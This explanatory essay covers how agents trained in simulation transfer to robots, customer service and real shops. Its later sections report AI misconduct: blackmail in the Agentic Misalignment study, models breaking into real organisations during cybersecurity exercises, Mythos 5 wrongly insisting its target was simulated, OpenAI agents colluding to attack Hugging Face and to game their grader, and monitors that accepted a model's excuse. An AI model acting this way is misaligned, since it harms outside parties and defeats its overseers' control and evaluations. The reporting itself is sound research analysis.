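Bolton and colleagues tested SIMA 2, DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds, in games it had not seen in training. These were ASKA, a game about building a Viking settlement, and Minecraft, using a set of tasks called MineDojo. SIMA 2 did better than the first SIMA in both, and completed some fairly complex tasks that the earlier agent could not. The researchers also tested it in worlds generated by Genie 3, but judged those attempts by looking at examples. They think its first attempts at a new game are getting close to those of a person who has never played it.

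Transfer from one virtual world to another leaves out most of what makes robots fail. Games look different, but pressing the "forward" key moves the character without any trouble from slack gears or a worn battery. An agent can become very good at unfamiliar games without ever having to deal with physical problems like these, or with a slippery cup.

Agents can even succeed in a game without seeing it. In October 2026, four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's leading model, finished Minecraft by killing its final dragon. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that they wrote 2,783 short programs to do it and died 605 times. The game sent them text listing the positions of blocks and creatures, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have, and a ready-made tool planned their routes. The agents divided up the work and learned from their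 losses, but they succeeded largely by programming, a skill that comes from formal training.

Evidence about the physical world is thinner. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that one of DeepMind's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This transfer is between real robots and still requires real examples. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that DeepMind had trained the system on every task in its demonstration video, using remote control by people, video and simulation. The video therefore doesn't show how the robots would handle a task they hadn't practised, or how much the simulation contributed.

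Planning may transfer from simulation to real robots more easily than movement does. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans the steps of a task and leaves the movements to another system. It did better than its predecessor whether it directed a simulated robot, a real one or a robot under a person's remote control. Movement remains difficult, and Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at DeepMind, said that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. In November 2026 DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which is meant to improve dexterity, reliability and speed of learning, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026).

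### Recognising danger to people

A robot can handle a cup without ever dropping it and still endanger people, for example by handing hot coffee to a toddler. Simulation should be especially useful for teaching robots about such dangers, because nobody would let them learn by trial and error with a real child, but simulated people are among the weakest parts of robot simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulated people usually follow fixed movement patterns with a few basic reactions, which a policy can exploit. For example, a robot may learn that it never needs to stop for people if the simulated ones always step aside.

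DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise hazards. In the first, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a model is given a situation, described or shown, and has to classify an instruction as desirable or undesirable. The model's answers are then compared with people's judgments. In some tests the model also gets a "constitution", a list of rules for robots.

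*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based partly on reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, estimate how severe it would be and predict what would happen if a robot told the grandmother. The table shows how the leading models of September 2025 did on 319 written cases.

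| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% (average of three models) |
| Would it be highly severe? | 88.7% (average of three models) |
| What effect would the robot's action have? | 74% (top models) |
| How severe would the injury be after the action? | 66% (top models) |

The models were better at identifying dangers than at deciding what to do about them. They were also worse at recognising risks in short videos of accidents about to happen than in text. Accuracy was 27% lower on video for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury was within half a second of people's answers in 56% of the videos. Smaller models, which are more likely to run on a robot because they respond quickly, generally scored lower.

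The worst results came from a test of the robot's own limits. A model might learn that its arms can't lift more than 20 kilograms, then have to point out which objects in a picture it could safely lift. Even the best model broke the rule 38.6% of the time, and the worst broke it 75% of the time. The models tested are now a year old, and later ones may do much better.

Jindal and colleagues improved the scores by generating examples with written reasoning about the robot's limits, then training models further with both imitation and reinforcement learning. These models did better than all the leading models they had tested. The training used scenes from everyday life, but the model only looked at a picture and gave an answer. It didn't act in a simulated room or have to deal with the results of its actions. In the test, a program could mark the answer by checking whether a point fell inside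 a box, much as it could mark a mathematics exercise.

The third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 and comes closer to testing conduct. According to Parada, it measures whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. DeepMind says Gemini Robotics ER 2 is its safest robot model so far. Hansen and Xu report that the model stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and restarted it only once the area was clear. This is useful, but a robot can stop for a person without understanding what would hurt them, as a lift door does. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier on its own.

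None of this shows that training in simulation improved a model's concern for people, or even its ability to recognise danger. The gain that Jindal and colleagues measured came from generated examples and practice at reasoning. DeepMind attributes the improvement in ER 2 to better reasoning about the physical world, but does not isolate any effect of simulators. Researchers could test for such an effect by giving ASIMOV-Agentic to matched copies of a model, only one of which had practised around simulated people. They could include some trials in which stopping for a person made the robot late and reduced its reward.

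## From simulated people and workplaces to real ones

An agent that works through a screen avoids the physical problems that robots face. The "cancel order" button in a copy of a web shop can behave exactly like the real one, but the shop's customers are harder to copy.

### A task, a customer and a scoring program

τ-bench, a set of customer-service exercises from 2024, shows how the parts of a simulated workplace fit together. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its 165 tasks, which are set in an airline and an online shop. Suppose one task concerns Sarah, who wants to return a kettle but keep the toaster she bought with it. A language model plays Sarah, following written instructions that describe her goal. The agent doesn't see those instructions. It gets the shop's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders,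 and it has to find out what Sarah wants by talking to her.

When the conversation ends, a program marks the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, explain that the agent succeeds only if it passes two checks, which amounts to a reward of

$$r = \mathbf{1}[D = D^*] \cdot \mathbf{1}[I \subseteq M]$$

where $D$ is the shop's database at the end, $D^*$ is the database as it should be, $I$ is any information the customer had to receive, and $M$ is what the agent wrote. If the agent returns the kettle and tells Sarah the refund she asked about, it gets 1. If it also returns the toaster, it gets 0, however pleasant the conversation was.

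Developers first used such exercises as tests, but the reward of 1 or 0 they produce is also enough for RL. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), at least one training method now uses a simulated user in the RL loop. The simulated user has a lot of influence there because it decides when the agent learns each fact. If "Sarah" blurts out her order number, invents a purchase or leaves early, the agent practises a different task from the one designed, and the reward may not reflect this. *UserProxyBench* therefore scores the simulated user separately from the agent. It checks whether the simulated user followed its instructions, which is a lower standard than resembling a person.

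Developers can simulate the software too. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained agents with a language model that predicted how a website would respond to each action. They tested the agents in WebArena, a collection of working websites that includes a shop and a forum, and reported scores more than 30% higher than the other methods they tried. Skill with software can evidently carry over from predicted web pages to working ones. But WebArena is itself a copy of the web, and its tasks don't involve dealing with impatient customers.

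### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 real people and kept everything else the same. The people, mostly English-speaking Americans, read the same instructions, talked to the same agent (GPT-5.2) and then filled in a survey. The researchers compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The table shows some differences between GPT-4o and the human participants.

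| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Real customers typically wrote that they needed help with a return and gave a first name, while simulated customers often supplied a full name, email address, order number and purchase date in their first message. When the agent was unhelpful, real customers sometimes got angry and asked why it couldn't just waive the fee. Simulated customers tended to politely suggest trying something else.

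To score each difference, the researchers used

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(m, h)}{m + h} \times 100$$

where $m$ is the model's figure and $h$ is the human one. GPT-4o's score for politeness is therefore $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \times 100$, or about 48. They combined many such scores with measures of how well the models predicted the agent's success and people's ratings of it. On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, one group of people compared with another scored 92.7, and the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Greater general ability didn't reliably make a model a better customer. Four models that other developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour did worse than most of the general-purpose ones.

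The agent looks better when simulated customers are easier to deal with than people. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The fine-tuned simulators produced lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators not following their instructions, rather than to more realistic behavior.

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries, choosing three for each possible number of successes in five simulated attempts, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average, but the gap was larger for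 some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

Part of the first discrepancy may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. Five failures in a row are often partly bad luck, and the same task would probably go better on another try with the same simulator. The choice of tasks can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. A developer who used the simulation to find the tasks that needed more practice would have picked some of the wrong ones.

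The agent's success rate also varied between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Results with simulated customers also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. With young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the agent succeeded between 43.5% and 46.2% of the time, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

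Both studies probably understate the gap because their participants were paid to act out problems from a written brief rather than dealing with their own.

Neither study trained an agent, so the effect on training is an inference. A robot can learn to exploit faulty physics in a simulator, and an agent could similarly learn to rely on simulated customers who volunteer their order numbers and never hang up. One could borrow domain randomisation from robotics and train with many kinds of simulated customer, some curt and some confused. However, making a single model curt on purpose is not easy. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions for GPT-5-mini to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

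### When the customer and the program disagree

Replacing the simulated customer with a real person would not fix the reward. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study often contradicted the scoring program about whether the agent had succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the conversations scored 0 to be successes, and a third of those scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes.

Some of this comes from flaws in the program. It accepts only one final state of the database, although a customer may be happy with another solution, and later audits have found errors in the tasks themselves. But customer satisfaction isn't the right standard either, because an agent that breaks the airline's rules to give a customer a refund will please that customer. Similarly, Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot at first pleased customers it had served badly.

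A language model's ratings of an agent cannot replace the customer's. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. An agent trained on such ratings might learn a manner that other language models rate highly but people find robotic.

### A simulated shop and a real one

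AI agents have run a vending business both in simulation and in an office kitchen. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, emails suppliers played by a language model, sets prices and restocks the machine. A formula calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, and no customers speak to the agent.

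Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 across five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude wrongly decided that its business had failed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People restocked a fridge on its instructions, and customers could message it. Anthropic's account, *Project Vend* (June 2025), reports that the shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and sometimes free items. After one employee joked about wanting a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, the agent began stocking metal cubes and selling them for less than they had cost.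 It also offered employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days.

None of these mistakes was possible in the simulation, which used a formula in place of people who could plead or joke. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. Another kind of failure, the agent's confusion about its own situation, had already ruined some of the simulated runs. In the real deployment, around 1 April, the agent claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and became alarmed when staff told it that it couldn't.

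The two used different models and tools, and there was only one real shop, so this is not a controlled comparison. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models, better tools and stricter procedures for checking costs, and it mostly stopped losing money. Staff still found weaknesses. For example, the agent was ready to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

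### When a model suspects a test

A real shop also shows how an agent behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. A cup slides the same way whatever the robot holding it believes, but a language model can detect that it is being evaluated and change its behaviour. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness (METR, 2026), and it makes good test results hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

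Suspecting that it is being tested can lead a model to behave better. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had models manage the email of a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so something else about the runs may have influenced both the statement and the blackmail. Still, a tester who saw only the runs the model called a test would have greatly underestimated the risk of blackmail.

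The same suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no need for restraint if its actions in a simulation harm nobody. In 2026 several models applied this reasoning, or at least used it as an excuse, when they acted on other people's computers.

### Exercises that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a staff review of 141,006 test runs. In the exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had misconfigured the machines so that they were connected to the internet, and three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

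In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. The company had not yet studied that case in depth. The table summarises the other three.

| Model | What it took the setting to be | What it did as signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
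| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence against this | Continued, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Continued at first, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been told something false and seemed to believe it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the September assessment in roughly the same way, blaming poor control over outside testing firms and saying that the models believed what the environment told them. But in that assessment, Anthropic withdraws the part about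 belief and concedes that it should not have made strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said.

Early in the run, for example, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and kept repeating this as evidence against it mounted. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task and so with nothing to gain from misreading it, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

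Anthropic also restarted the run from various points and edited the evidence to make the setting look more real. Mythos 5 was then more likely to mention possible harm to real people, but it behaved much as before and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not.

An agent that gave real weight to the harm would have stopped much sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model thinks it 95% likely that its target is simulated, that finishing the exercise is worth 10 and that damaging a real company costs 1,000. Going ahead is then worth

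$$10 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -40$$

so the model should stop and ask, even though it is probably right about the simulation. Mythos 5 wasn't wholly indifferent to harm, since proof did stop it, but it demanded far more evidence than a cautious person would.

Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and almost never questioned whether it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of what was off limits might have prevented the incident. The internal research model appears to have behaved best, but when Anthropic restarted its run, most of the new attempts continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck.

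This kind of conduct can also occur without a false statement about internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. The model took a series of unauthorised actions in that test too.

### Agents that knew the target was real

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the transcripts. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

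These agents knew that they were taking a test and that Hugging Face was not part of it. They were told to use one specified weakness in a target program and that any other approach would fail. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be done that way. Many agents worked this out and began looking for ways to deceive the program that marked them. They had read a paper about the test and expected the program to examine their transcripts for cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the marking worked. But OpenAI's program did no such check, and a shortcut the agents had found within hours would have earned full marks.

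The agents showed plenty of moral knowledge in the transcripts. In a sample the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another blocked a plan to email a real researcher for access, saying this would be manipulation, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But these concerns rarely changed what agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it." Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

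The agents were considerate towards each other. They shared discoveries that were of no use to themselves, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results might help the rest. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training could explain why they helped each other, but the investigators did not have the scope to check. If it does, the incident supports Hubinger's worry about agents that cooperate with each other but not with people.

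Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators warn that its summaries may be too charitable. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds doesn't depend on charitable summaries, because it rests partly on the agents' own words.

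### Whether restraint can be practised in simulation

The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents call for different remedies. Better evidence about the setting might have stopped the internal research model, and clearer limits might have stopped Opus 4.7. Neither would have helped much with agents that had already written down that the target was real and off limits, because those agents needed to give that knowledge more weight than getting a passing score.

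There is only weak evidence that training in simulations, where nothing an agent breaks belongs to anyone, gave Mythos 5 its habit of reading evidence in its own favour. Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the habit and found no single cause. Examples appeared during RL but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding the habit. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it on a test that the model had not trained on. This is modest support for practising restraint in simulation, although the test was also a simulation.

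The same difficulty affects attempts to measure improvement in newer models. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. On a real network, they might have behaved well in some of those attempts and wrongly made the same claim in others.

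A supervisor who reads the reasoning may not be able to tell them apart. When Anthropic tried some of its newer automatic monitors on the original Mythos 5 transcript, the monitors also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. A better test is to edit the evidence and see whether the model's behavior changes, because this doesn't rely on the model's own account of what it believes. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.
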